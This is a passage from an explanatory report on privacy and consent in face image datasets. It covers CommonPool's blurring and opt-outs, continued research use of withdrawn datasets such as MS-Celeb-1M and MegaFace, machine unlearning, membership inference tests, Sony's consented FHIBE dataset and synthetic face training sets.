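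Users can also turn off the blurring with a setting in the download script, which has to fetch the original picture in any case. Someone who wants to build a face dataset can use the face positions in the table to extract the faces. Even where the blurring works, the caption may still include the person's name.

CommonPool's makers reported that models trained on blurred pictures did about as well on their tests as models trained on the originals. Most developers would therefore lose little by leaving the blurring on, but the makers could not force them to, because the unblurred pictures are on other people's servers. The makers could instead have left out every picture with a detected face. SCRFD found faces in about a quarter of the 100,000 samples, so this would have removed some three billion pairs and left more than nine billion. Models trained on the rest would presumably have been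 worse at depicting people, which may be why the makers chose blurring.

### How owners say no

Some people who put pictures online try to limit their use. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in CommonPool by searching 4.8 million samples with English captions for copyright notices in three places.

| Where the notice was | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
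| In the caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| In text visible in the picture | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| In the copyright field of the Exif data | 108,951 | 2.27% |
| In at least one of these places | 123,096 | 2.56% |

The first three counts add up to 123,843, which is 747 more than the number of samples with any notice, so at most 747 samples, or 0.6% of those with a notice, had one in more than one place. A developer who filtered out pictures with a notice in the caption would miss more than 90% of those with a notice elsewhere. Lee and colleagues found almost the same shares in a sample ten times larger, and estimate that about 122 million English samples in the full dataset have a notice.

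Watermarks are more common but harder for software to detect. Lee and colleagues checked 955 random pictures by eye and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. They then tested four detection programs using F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed watermarks and false alarms. The program that did best on a standard test scored 96.7 there but only 46.8 on the CommonPool pictures, where no program reached 55. The programs tended to mistake any writing in a picture for a watermark.

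Websites can refuse scraping on behalf of their users. The 50 domains that supplied the most pictures account for about 45% of the English samples, and 60% of the samples from these domains came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping. A site can also publish a robots.txt file listing the pages that automated programs should not visit. Common Crawl obeys these files, but CommonPool draws on Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to refuse AI crawlers. CommonPool's download script does not check robots.txt. By default, it does skip any picture that carries its own refusal, so a site owner who wants to keep the script away has to mark every picture.

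Even a careful developer could miss a blog's refusal, because many sites store their pictures on another company's servers. CommonPool's table gives the address of the picture file, and the terms and robots.txt at that address may differ from the blog's.

A copyright notice claims ownership, which is not quite the same as refusing AI training, and many photographers wrote theirs before anyone trained image generators. Lee and colleagues reasonably treat it as a sign that the owner has not given free permission. But these signals come from photographers and websites, not from the people in the pictures. Parents who post snapshots rarely add a copyright notice or a watermark, so a developer cannot infer anything about the family's wishes from the lack of one.

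### Why opting out means finding yourself first

Both datasets came with a way to request removal. LAION gave an email address for requests and built a web page where people could search LAION-5B by text or image. The page is now offline, but its code is still available. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, offers a tool from Spawning AI that lets people search for their information and remove it.

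To use such a tool, Ana would have to know that the dataset exists, suspect that her father's old blog is in it, and find one row among 12.8 billion. Searching for her name works only if the caption includes it. Searching with a photograph returns pictures that look similar overall, perhaps hundreds of other girls with birthday cakes. Searching by face would work much better, but someone would first have to build a search engine similar to Clearview's.

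If Ana succeeded, she would remove only one row from one table. The same photograph might be at other addresses, and each developer who had already downloaded it would still have a copy. Even people who find their own pictures in a dataset may get no help. When someone asked LAION to remove their medical records from LAION-5B, a member of the team replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

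Like Photobucket, the dataset makers could not easily reach the people shown, and an opt-out at least helps those who are persistent. But silence is no better evidence of consent here than it was in Photobucket's case. The makers were much better able to act than Ana, because they could have searched every caption for a child's name and age before releasing the table. Such a filter would have missed many cases, but it would not have required a four-year-old's family to hear about the dataset.

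People can search LAION-5B and CommonPool only because both datasets are public. Human Rights Watch notes that nobody outside an AI company can examine the private datasets it builds.

### Whether image models link names to faces

The caption "Ana Souza, 4, blows out her candles" pairs a name with a face, so an image generator could in principle learn to draw Ana when someone types her name. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested for such links with 1,269 people who have English Wikipedia articles, from film stars to people whose articles get few readers. It paired each real name with a similar made-up one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for the actress Jodie Foster. Four image generators then produced four pictures for every name, and ArcFace computed a face embedding of each picture.

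If a generator has learned someone's face, its four pictures should resemble one another. Alper and colleagues measured this with a score they call dispersion:

δ = (1/4) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of picture i and ē is the average of the four. Because every embedding has length 1, the formula simplifies to δ = 0.75 × (1 − c), where c is the average cosine similarity between two of the pictures. The score is 0 for four identical faces and 0.75 for four faces with an average similarity of zero. For SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, the made-up names averaged 0.58. A second score measured how closely the average face for one name resembled the average face for any other name, since a generator tends to produce a generic face for a name it does not recognize.

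The researchers combined the two scores to tell real names from made-up ones. Given a random real name and a random made-up one, their method picked the real one 86% of the time for SDXL, and 95% of the time when they used only the more famous half of the list. For the other three generators, the overall figure was between 77% and 79%. For the least famous tenth of the list, the results ranged from 41% to 56% across the four generators, about the same as guessing.

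This is mildly reassuring for Ana. Even the obscure people in the test have Wikipedia articles, and there are probably more captioned pictures of them online than of a child on one family blog. If generators cannot draw those people from their names, they probably cannot draw her either. But this is an inference, because Alper and colleagues tested only public figures. The four generators also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may memorize more. Even if a generator could not produce Ana's face from her name, her picture could still be in the training data.

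The two versions of SDXL drew a recognizable likeness of the actress Casey Wilson, while two generators from the Flux family drew someone else. Users have speculated that Flux's developer rewrote the captions or removed people's names from them before training. If so, developers may be able to weaken the link between names and faces without first finding each person.

The method needs no photograph of the person and no access to the training data, so Ana's father could prompt an image generator for four pictures of "Ana Souza" and check whether they all show the same girl. He should not rely on the result, because Alper and colleagues warn that their scores can be wrong about any single name, and many other people are called Ana Souza.

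## Whether withdrawing datasets and deleting models worked

LAION could publish a cleaned table of links, but it could not take back copies of the old one. The use of such copies is easier to trace in face recognition, where researchers name their training data in published papers. These papers show that several withdrawn face datasets were still in use in 2026. Deleting a trained model is a stronger remedy, but outsiders can rarely verify it, and deletion does little to stop software from recognizing the people in the photographs.

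### Three takedowns

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, mostly celebrities. It used search engines to collect the pictures and didn't ask the people in them, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. The dataset's users included military researchers and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii. Researchers used DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus, to train programs that follow someone from one camera to the next.

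Adam Harvey, who later audited MegaFace, documented who was using the two datasets, and the Financial Times reported on his work. Both datasets were offline by June 2019. Microsoft said its research challenge was over, but Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, said in a report carried by BusinessDay that Microsoft's lawyers had probably worried that the company had no basis for processing faces under Article 9 of the GDPR.

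The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, eight months after the New York Times traced families whose photos were in it. The university said that its challenge had ended and that the platform was too burdensome to maintain. Explanations like these give people who already have a copy no reason to delete it. If Microsoft or the university had written that the people shown never agreed to be included, other universities would have had more reason to ask their researchers to stop using the datasets.

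### Use after withdrawal

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or Labeled Faces in the Wild in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). Their blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reports that at least 135 papers using DukeMTMC data came out after its takedown, many of them at prestigious conferences. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of an early LAION collection, reports hundreds of such uses for the two withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, combined. Papers take months to appear, so some researchers had probably finished their experiments before June 2019, and these counts overstate how many people knowingly used withdrawn data.

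Much of the use was through derived datasets, which people make by cleaning, cropping or relabelling existing ones. At least 20 are based on Labeled Faces in the Wild, according to Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*. That benchmark was itself derived from half a million captioned news pictures collected in 2003, as Harvey explains in *Origins and Endpoints*.

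According to *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026), about half of MS-Celeb-1M was noise, such as pictures filed under the wrong person. Because of this, other researchers cleaned it and released the results as MS1MV2 (5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people) and MS1MV3 (5.2 million pictures of 93,431 people). Microsoft's takedown therefore removed the version that researchers had the least reason to use. During the pandemic, people also added artificial face masks to pictures from withdrawn datasets to train systems to recognize masked faces. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes that derived datasets sometimes lose the originals' warnings.

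An earlier study found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022. The drop may mostly reflect the search method, which was to search Google for the dataset's name together with "GitHub". This could miss projects that use the derived dataset MS1MV3, or a model trained on it, because they need not mention MS-Celeb-1M.

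Even very small datasets have survived takedowns. In 2013 Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Wilmington, announced a set of about 10,000 pictures of 38 people, which he had extracted from YouTube videos in which trans people documented their hormone therapy. Kayser-Bril reports in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* that the pictures were still online years after Ricanek had supposedly taken them down.

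### Withdrawn data in 2026

In *How Private is Private?* (October 2026), Wei, Yu and colleagues presented a benchmark for software that disguises faces in pictures. They pooled MegaFace and MS1MV2 with two other datasets, Glint360K and WebFace42M, and filtered the resulting 70 million or so pictures down to 99,928 pictures of 2,069 people.

All four sources are connected to a withdrawn dataset. The University of Washington had withdrawn one of them, MegaFace. MS1MV2 is a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and Glint360K extends MS1MV2. WebFace42M has its own pictures, but part of its list of names came from MS-Celeb-1M. When Dai and colleagues searched WebFace42M for the people in MS1MV3, their software flagged matches for 88.6% of them. Some of those matches are probably wrong, since a human check of similar matches for another dataset confirmed only 69%. Still, withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M did not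 prevent other researchers from collecting new pictures of many of the same people.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the four sources gave individual consent. They describe the people as mostly public figures, but MegaFace's faces came from ordinary Flickr accounts. MegaFace supplied about 7% of the pictures in the pool but more than a fifth of the identities. Few of its families probably remain in the final benchmark, because the selection favoured people with many pictures and MegaFace averages only seven per person.

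The benchmark's makers also took more care than MegaFace's makers had. They published lists of file names and processing scripts instead of pictures, offered removal on request, and told users to get the pictures from the "original providers". But the University of Washington no longer provides MegaFace, and Microsoft no longer provides the pictures behind MS1MV2, so many users will need somebody's old copy. Unlike the people in the photographs, the people who rated the disguised faces for the study had to give consent and could stop at any time.

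Two other papers from 2026 discuss their use of withdrawn data. In *FunFace* (April 2026), Babnik, Boutros and colleagues tested a new loss function by training models on MS1MV2, MS1MV3 and WebFace4M, a smaller set from the WebFace family. They state that MS-Celeb-1M has been withdrawn and that they do not redistribute it. They also tested their models on TinyFace, which other researchers had made from MegaFace, but their ethical statement does not mention that MegaFace was withdrawn too.

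In *Picture the Epsilon* (August 2026), Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues report that they got VGGFace2, a withdrawn set of 3.3 million pictures, from a third-party site that offered it under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone who downloads that copy sees permission to use the pictures but may never learn that the original maintainers stopped distributing them. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues knew about the withdrawal, and they write that earlier public availability does not settle questions of consent.

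WebFace42M disappeared with no known announcement. Dai and colleagues downloaded it from the official site in December 2024. By June 2025 the Internet Archive recorded the download page as failing, and the address now leads to a domain registrar's parking page. The makers may have withdrawn the dataset or let the domain expire. Dai and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has withdrawn any of the datasets they used, but one of them, MS1MV3, was derived from a withdrawn dataset. A researcher who knows only the name of a derived dataset can easily miss what happened to its source.

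These four papers show that copies still circulate and that researchers use them in published work. Because the papers are not a random sample, they cannot show how common this is or whether it has become rarer since 2021. A search for papers that discuss withdrawal also misses researchers who use a withdrawn dataset without mentioning its withdrawal. The papers don't show what companies train on either, because companies seldom publish their data sources.

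### Why researchers keep using the data

Babnik and colleagues say they used MS1MV2 so that their results could be compared with earlier ones. A new loss function might look better only because its inventors trained on better pictures, so researchers compare methods trained on the same data. Babnik and colleagues' main table has eleven earlier results for MS1MV2 but only two for WebFace4M. Without MS1MV2, they would have had to retrain the older methods themselves or compare their work with fewer of them.

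This is a real scientific reason, but it would justify using the dataset forever, because every paper that reports a result on MS1MV2 adds another result for later papers to match. The dataset also wasn't essential to this paper's main finding. On TinyFace, the new method ranked the right person first more often than its closest competitor, by 0.9 percentage points when trained on MS1MV2, 2.1 on MS1MV3 and 1.3 on WebFace4M, which doesn't contain the MS-Celeb pictures.

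Other reasons concern licences and ethics rules. Wei and colleagues point out that the source licences permit research and derived works. Babnik and colleagues consider formal ethics review unnecessary because they collected no new data from people. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues reach the same conclusion under US regulations, partly because VGGFace2 labels people by number and they never tried to link those numbers to names. As a result, later uses of people's photographs may get no ethics review, even if those people never agreed to the original collection.

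Better notices would help, but experience with retracted scientific papers suggests they would not be enough. Journals announce retractions and databases record them, but *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about a third of the 38,422 retracted papers it searched for are in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models. For 79% of those, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. In another sample, the research database OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers, yet more than half of the papers were cited at least a year after the retraction. Withdrawn face datasets are harder to track because copies circulate under new names and on other sites.

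### What remains after the photographs are deleted

Suppose a company deletes every picture of a girl from its servers. Her embeddings may still be in its gallery, and its trained network has not changed. Developers may also have made new models from that network:

- **Fine-tuned models.** A developer can take the finished network and continue training it on other pictures, for example from security cameras. The new model starts from weights that her photographs helped to set.
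- **Distilled models.** A developer can train a smaller network, the student, to give the same embeddings as the original, the teacher.

For distillation, the developer can use the loss

L = ‖s(x) − t(x)‖²

where s(x) and t(x) are the student's and teacher's embeddings of a picture x. The pictures x can be entirely new. The student then learns from a network trained on the girl's face without ever processing her photograph, and a search of its training data would not find her.

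An order to delete a model can also cover models derived from it if it is worded broadly, as the FTC's order on the Ever app was, but someone has to know where those models are. Models trained on MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 are available for download, and Wei and colleagues used both kinds to measure how well software hides a face. Even if the makers of those models deleted the originals, they could not delete other people's copies or the models others had built on them.

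### Are people in the training data easier to recognize?

Dulhanty and Wong found that a model was about four percentage points better at identifying people it had trained on. The model was trained on the cleaned MS-Celeb-1M set now known as MS1MV3, so their study of the effects of inclusion relied on withdrawn data. The experiment involved millions of searches, but searches for the same person are not independent, so the result is less precise than it would be if they were.

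Dai and colleagues describe a more controlled experiment in which Haiyu Wu and colleagues trained models with and without images of the people in the test. Including them raised accuracy by 0.04 to 1.01 percentage points. Good models were already close to perfect on most of these tests, so the benefit could be larger on harder ones.

Dai and colleagues therefore tested a stricter setting. They had a model trained on WebFace42M compare pictures of the people in MS1MV3, most of whom were also in its training data. They chose the similarity cut-off at which only one in a million pairs of different people would count as a match. The model missed 1.38% of pairs that showed the same person. When they removed everyone flagged as being in the training data, and duplicates among the rest, it missed 19.14%. Random groups of the same size gave almost the same result as the full set, so the smaller number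 of people did not cause the increase.

Most of that gap comes from using a higher cut-off for outsiders, and does not mean that they are harder to find. The model gave higher similarity scores to some pairs of different people when neither was in its training data, so the researchers had to raise the cut-off from 0.34 to 0.53 to keep false matches equally rare. A police force would normally use one cut-off for everyone. At 0.34, the model missed 4.72% of genuine pairs among the outsiders, compared with 1.38% in the full set.

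People in the training data are thus somewhat easier to recognize, but probably less likely to be mistaken for strangers. Inclusion may cause both differences, but the size of its effects is uncertain because Dai and colleagues did not retrain the model without the people they removed. People missing from a collection as large as WebFace42M may be more obscure and have worse pictures or labels. Some pairs of supposed strangers could also be the same person under two names, which the removal of duplicates did not catch.

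All three experiments suggest that people usually remain easy to recognize after a developer removes their pictures from the training data. Rohit Chopra made the better argument for deleting a model when he said of Everalbum that a company should not profit from data it obtained by deception.

### Retraining and unlearning

A developer who wants to remove photographs from a model without giving it up has three main options.

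| Method | What the developer does | Cost | Could the photographs still affect the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Starts again from random weights, without the photographs | A complete training run | No, if nothing else made from them is used |
| Sharded retraining | Trains separate models on separate parts of the data, then retrains only the parts that contained the photographs | Part of a training run | No, on the same condition |
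| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the weights of the existing model | Often small | Yes |

The condition in the last column matters because developers often use an older model to clean and label new training data. If the older model learned from the deleted photographs, those photographs may still influence which pictures the new model trains on.

Sharded retraining works best when few people ask for removal. Suppose a developer divides the people in a dataset at random into S parts, called shards, and r people then ask to leave. The expected number of shards to retrain is

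S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^r)

If developers split the training data into 20 shards and train a separate model on each, one deletion request means retraining one model, or 5% of the work. Ten requests affect 8 shards on average, and 50 affect 18.5, which is nearly a full training run. Developers must divide the data before training, because they can't split a model already trained on all of it.

Face recognition has a further difficulty, because a network learns to tell people apart by comparing many of them. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 models on all or part of WebFace4M, which has 205,990 people. Twenty equal shards of this dataset would have about 10,300 people each. On a test balanced across four ethnic groups, one of their larger networks had an error rate of 16.8% after training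 on 10,000 people and 1.5% after training on everyone. These are equal error rates, measured at the cut-off where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Combining the 20 models would recover some of the lost accuracy, but Öztürk and Marcel did not test this. The developer would have to run all 20 on every picture and combine their similarity scores, because embeddings from separately trained networks are not directly comparable.

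Approximate unlearning avoids these costs. In one simple version, the developer repeatedly changes the weights w by

w ← w + η∇L_forget − η∇L_keep

Here L_forget is the loss on the photographs to remove, L_keep is the loss on the rest, η is a small step size, and ∇ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Each step therefore makes the model worse on the photographs to remove and is meant to keep it accurate on the rest.

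It is difficult to know when to stop making a model forget a face. The result should behave like a model that never trained on the girl, and such a model would usually still recognize her. If the developer continues until the model fails to recognize her, it has learned to treat her face unusually, which could reveal that someone removed her. The correct amount of forgetting is somewhere between the behaviour of the original model and that of a retrained one, and a developer can find it reliably only by doing the retraining that the method was meant to avoid.

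### Testing whether someone was in the training data

Membership inference tests look for traces of particular people or pictures in a trained model. They could help someone who suspects that a company used their photographs, or a regulator who wants to check a claim of deletion.

Training pulls each person's embeddings together, so pictures of someone in the training data may form a tighter group than pictures of someone the model has not seen. Öztürk and Marcel measured this in several ways. The simplest takes k pictures of a person and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings e:

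s̄ = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Three pictures whose pairs have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 get a score of 0.6. A high score suggests that the person was in the training data. Öztürk and Marcel measured how well such scores work with the AUC, the chance that a random person from the training data scores higher than a random person from outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The table gives its range across nine types of model after the longest training tested, using outsiders from the same source.

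| People in training data | AUC, best single score | AUC, four scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The test works almost perfectly on small models and poorly on large ones, which helps explain why some earlier studies of small models reported accuracies as high as 99%. Google trained FaceNet on photographs of about 8 million people. If the trend continues, the signal in a model of that size would be very weak.

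Even the best result for 100,000 people would be poor evidence about an individual. If the scores of insiders and outsiders follow two bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.80 can flag 46% of insiders while flagging 10% of outsiders. Suppose 8% of the people tested were in the training data, which is roughly the share of accounts in Yahoo's Flickr collection that supplied pictures to MegaFace. Among 10,000 people, the test would flag about 370 of the 800 insiders and 920 of the 9,200 outsiders, so only 29% of the people flagged would have been in the training data.

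The choice of photographs can also change the answer. Pictures from many angles have less similar embeddings, even if the person was in the training data. Öztürk and Marcel estimate that adding profile views to the outsiders' pictures can raise the apparent AUC by 0.26, more than the real effect of training in their models trained on 100,000 people. In WebFace42M, Dai and colleagues found that for people their model had not trained on, the first four pictures in each person's file had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.60 for four random ones. A family that submitted ten pictures from one wedding could therefore get a high score simply because the pictures were alike.

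Proving that a developer used one specific photograph is harder still. The scores above concern a person, so a different picture of that person could have produced the same result. Some tests examine single pictures, and one correctly classified up to 90% of them in three face models. But that test needs access to the network's internal calculations, which a company is unlikely to give to someone who might sue it. The network could also have learned from an identical copy of the photograph on another site, or inherited the effect from an older model.

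For the same reasons, passing a membership test is weak evidence that unlearning worked. If the original model of 100,000 people gave only a weak sign that the girl was in its training data, the adjusted model could show no sign of her even if the developer had barely changed it. Small samples make certification even harder. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues tested whether generated faces revealed which of two people they came from. With nine or ten test pictures per person, their classifier separated some pairs perfectly, but the method could not certify any loss of privacy at the required confidence level until they used about 30 pictures per person. Regulators may therefore have to keep relying on sworn statements, as the FTC did with Ever, unless they can inspect a company's servers and training records.

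### What the audits achieved

Audits gave people information that no company or university had offered them. Harvey's work on MegaFace and the newspaper investigation showed families where their pictures had gone, and the CommonPool audit showed that blurring had missed millions of faces. The links that came with the Flickr datasets made pictures traceable, which made it possible for two photographers to sue IBM and four other companies, though no court found that any of the five had broken the law.

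Audits also led to takedowns. In the clearest example, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the makers of Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, withdrew it in response to an audit that found offensive labels. The timing suggests that publicity also led Microsoft to withdraw MS-Celeb-1M, although the company gave another reason. Takedowns are useful even when old copies survive, because they make a dataset harder for newcomers to find and stop its makers from handing out more copies.

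Norms have changed too, but mainly on disclosure. The makers of MegaFace distributed pictures without crediting the photographers. In 2026, Wei, Babnik, Zareian Jahromi and their colleagues all discussed where their data came from and declined to redistribute the pictures, but still used them. Admitting a problem takes only a few sentences, whereas researchers who give up the data may no longer be able to compare their results with earlier work.

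Some auditors doubt that takedowns help. *Multimodal datasets* calls closing datasets after an audit "often a step backwards", because it does little about the underlying problems. Outsiders lose access to public datasets they could examine, while the largest private collections remain closed to scrutiny. For example, Dai and colleagues used WebFace42M to show that its makers had failed to remove people who also appeared in a major test set, but anyone who wants to check this finding now has to get a copy of the dataset from someone other than its makers.

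Peng and colleagues recommend stewardship, in which someone stays responsible for a dataset throughout its life. A steward could stop general downloads while keeping one secure copy for auditors and a search tool for the people shown. It could also tell known users why the dataset was withdrawn and ask them to delete their copies. The University of Washington had records of who requested MegaFace, so it could have written to them in June 2020. The *State of AI Ethics Report* identifies funding as a major obstacle, because universities and journals reward new results much more than the upkeep of old data.

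## Face datasets built with consent, and synthetic faces

Managing old datasets better doesn't supply the consent their makers never asked for. The two main alternatives for developers who want to avoid that problem are to pay people who agree to the use of their pictures or to generate pictures of people who do not exist.

### Sony AI's FHIBE

The leading dataset built with consent is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony's research arm released in November 2025. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Contractors recruited people online to send in pictures of themselves. Participants could submit old pictures, so part of FHIBE probably comes from personal albums. All participants were adults, so researchers cannot use the dataset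 to test how well a model works on children.

Everyone shown in Sony's FHIBE image dataset had to sign a consent form, including any friend or relative posing beside the participant. According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, participants learned beforehand that Sony would publish their pictures with details such as age and ancestry, that others could use the pictures to develop and evaluate AI, and that strangers might misuse them to make deepfakes or impersonate participants online. The documents were only in English, so participants first had to pass a short English test.

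Sony did not accept residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington or California. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason, but the first three are the states whose biometric laws made Everalbum more careful. Sony seems to have considered it too risky to include people from these states, even with signed consent forms.

Participants had to be paid at least their local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment was 12 times that. Annotators marked each bystander who had not consented, an image generator painted background over them, and staff then checked every picture by hand. About 10% of the pictures had something painted out, including objects such as licence plates. Xiang and colleagues preferred this to blurring faces because a tattoo or birthmark can still identify someone whose face is blurred. Sony used a version of Stable Diffusion as the generator, and that model was trained on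 LAION-5B, which includes pictures of people who had not consented.

A signed form does not prove that the signer is the person in the picture. Of 28,703 pictures delivered, Sony rejected 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It later removed another 3,848 because it suspected that people had submitted photographs of someone else. It then searched online for pictures of 400 people chosen at random from the 2,017 who remained. It found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) and removed those people. At that rate, a similar search would find about 57 of the 1,617 people not checked. Some people found this way may have posted their own pictures. Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay, and higher pay for groups that were hard to recruit, attracted some of the fraud.

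### Withdrawing from FHIBE

Participants can withdraw some or all of their pictures at any time and keep the money. According to Hutiri and Hoag, Sony aims to handle requests within 30 days. It checks the person's identity, publishes a new version of the dataset without the pictures, and emails everyone who downloaded the old version, telling them to delete it. Where possible, it substitutes similar pictures of someone else. Participants agreed in advance that withdrawal would not affect software or publications that others had already made from their data. Sony also promised not to keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

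By October 2026, Sony had moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, and had used its contract with earlier downloaders to recall the dataset. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* ended all their licences and required them to delete every copy, though they can apply again through Mozilla. This recall is much stronger than the withdrawal of MegaFace, but Sony cannot inspect other people's computers, and no public figures show how many downloaders complied.

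### Large enough to test, too small to train

Under the terms in the datasheet, companies and researchers may use FHIBE to test models for fairness. They may not train models on it, except for methods that detect or reduce bias, and they may not use it to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition.

Meta's two Casual Conversations datasets are also mainly for testing fairness. The first has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities, and the second has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Xiang and colleagues note that people in the second set mostly face the camera indoors, with only their head and shoulders visible. They also note that Meta gives no details of how it obtained consent for that set.

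A test set can be fairly small because developers can compare its pictures in many combinations. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE's consented photographs to make 15,474 pairs showing the same person and almost five million pairs of different people with the same pronouns and similar skin colour. They found that three face recognition models, including versions of ArcFace and FaceNet, were less accurate for people who use "she", and traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles among those people. Other researchers had trained all three models on VGGFace2 or a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, both withdrawn datasets of faces collected without consent.

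FHIBE has pictures of fewer than 2,000 people, and training requires far more. Even 10,000 people gave poor accuracy in Öztürk and Marcel's experiments. FHIBE's pictures cost Sony $308,500, or $10.75 for each one delivered and $30 for each one published. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. Neither figure includes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

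A dataset the size of WebFace42M, with 42 million pictures, would cost about $450 million at $10.75 per picture. No university could pay that, but it is less than the $650 million Facebook paid to settle with its Illinois users. The price should be lower for a training set, because it would not need FHIBE's detailed annotations. Finding two million willing people and verifying their identities may be harder than paying them.

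### Payment and open-ended consent

About 72% of FHIBE's pictures come from lower-middle-income economies. If the contractors had passed on the full $10.75 per picture, someone who supplied six would have earned about $65. That could be several days' wages in some of those economies, so poor participants may find it hard to refuse.

Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, who also worked on FHIBE, raise this problem in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023). They point out that efforts to reduce racial bias have involved soliciting homeless people of colour for face data. Lower pay would not obviously be fairer, since people in scraped datasets get nothing. Sony's rules reduced the pressure somewhat. People who withdraw keep their payment, and contractors could not reward participants for recruiting others or help them through sign-up, which might have made them feel rushed.

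It is also difficult to inform people about research that nobody has planned yet. Someone who joined FHIBE in 2023 agreed to tests of AI systems that companies may not build until 2040. Andrews and colleagues describe a study that obtained consent and then trained a model to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces. Critics objected that such a model could help China surveil Uyghurs, and it is unclear whether the participants had understood this risk.

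FHIBE bans most training, so its consent form is more specific than a general agreement to "AI research". For wider uses, Andrews and colleagues suggest dynamic consent, in which participants decide about each new use, or a board of participants who decide for the group. Either could work for future tests. But someone who changes their mind after a developer has trained a model on their face has the same problem as the people in scraped datasets.

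### How a generator invents a person

A training set needs many different pictures of each person. To make these for someone who does not exist, developers often work backwards from a face embedding:

1. They choose an embedding for the invented person that is far from those of the other people in the set.
2. They alter it slightly for each new picture.
3. A generator, which they have trained on real faces, turns every altered embedding into a picture with its own pose, lighting and expression.
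4. A face recognition model checks the results, and the developers discard pictures that look too unlike the intended person or too much like someone else. The rest get the same identity label.

The size of the alterations matters. Suppose the original embedding has n numbers and length 1, and for every picture the developer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each number. The cosine similarity between two altered embeddings is then, on average, about

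1 / (1 + nσ²)

With 512 numbers, this is 0.83 for σ = 0.02, 0.44 for σ = 0.05 and 0.16 for σ = 0.1. A model learns little from pictures that are too similar, but if they are too different, they no longer show one person and the identity label is wrong.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, measured how similar pictures of the same invented person are in existing datasets. In Vec2Face, which builds pictures from embeddings, the average similarity was 0.46 for two pictures of the same person and 0.01 for pictures of different people. In HyperFace, the average for the same person was 0.64, which they thought might be too high for training.

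### How well synthetic faces train a model

Borsukiewicz and colleagues compiled results for 25 synthetic datasets in October 2025. They compared these mainly with CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,414 real pictures of 10,575 people. The table gives the average accuracy on five standard tests, in which a model decides whether two real photographs show the same person.

| Training set | Accuracy with about 500,000 pictures | Accuracy of the largest version |
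|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 94.7% | – |
| VariFace | 94.1% | 95.7% (6 million pictures) |
| VIGFace | 92.6% | 94.9% (6 million) |
| MorphFace | 93.3% | 94.2% (1.2 million) |
| Vec2Face | 92.0% | 93.5% (20 million) |
| DigiFace-1M | 83.5% | 85.3% (1.2 million) |

Progress has been rapid. Kim and colleagues report 74.75% for SynFace, a synthetic set from 2021, and a later attempt to reproduce its results reached only 68%. But no synthetic set in the comparison beat CASIA-WebFace at the same size. VariFace and VIGFace needed about twelve times as many pictures to beat it, and neither is public. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) also reports beating CASIA-WebFace on the five tests. Its version of the same size averages 93.9%, so that result must come from a larger version. On two other tests, its model was 7.2 and 2.9 percentage points behind CASIA-WebFace's.

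CASIA-WebFace is also a weak point of comparison, because it dates from 2014 and is small by current standards. On three of the five tests, a model trained on the largest version of VariFace averaged 97.2% accuracy, while one trained on Glint360K, which contains 17 million real pictures, averaged 99.1%. The model trained on synthetic faces therefore made about three times as many errors. On a test of four ethnic groups, a model trained on VariFace scored 93.7%, and one trained on MS-Celeb-1M scored 98.3%.

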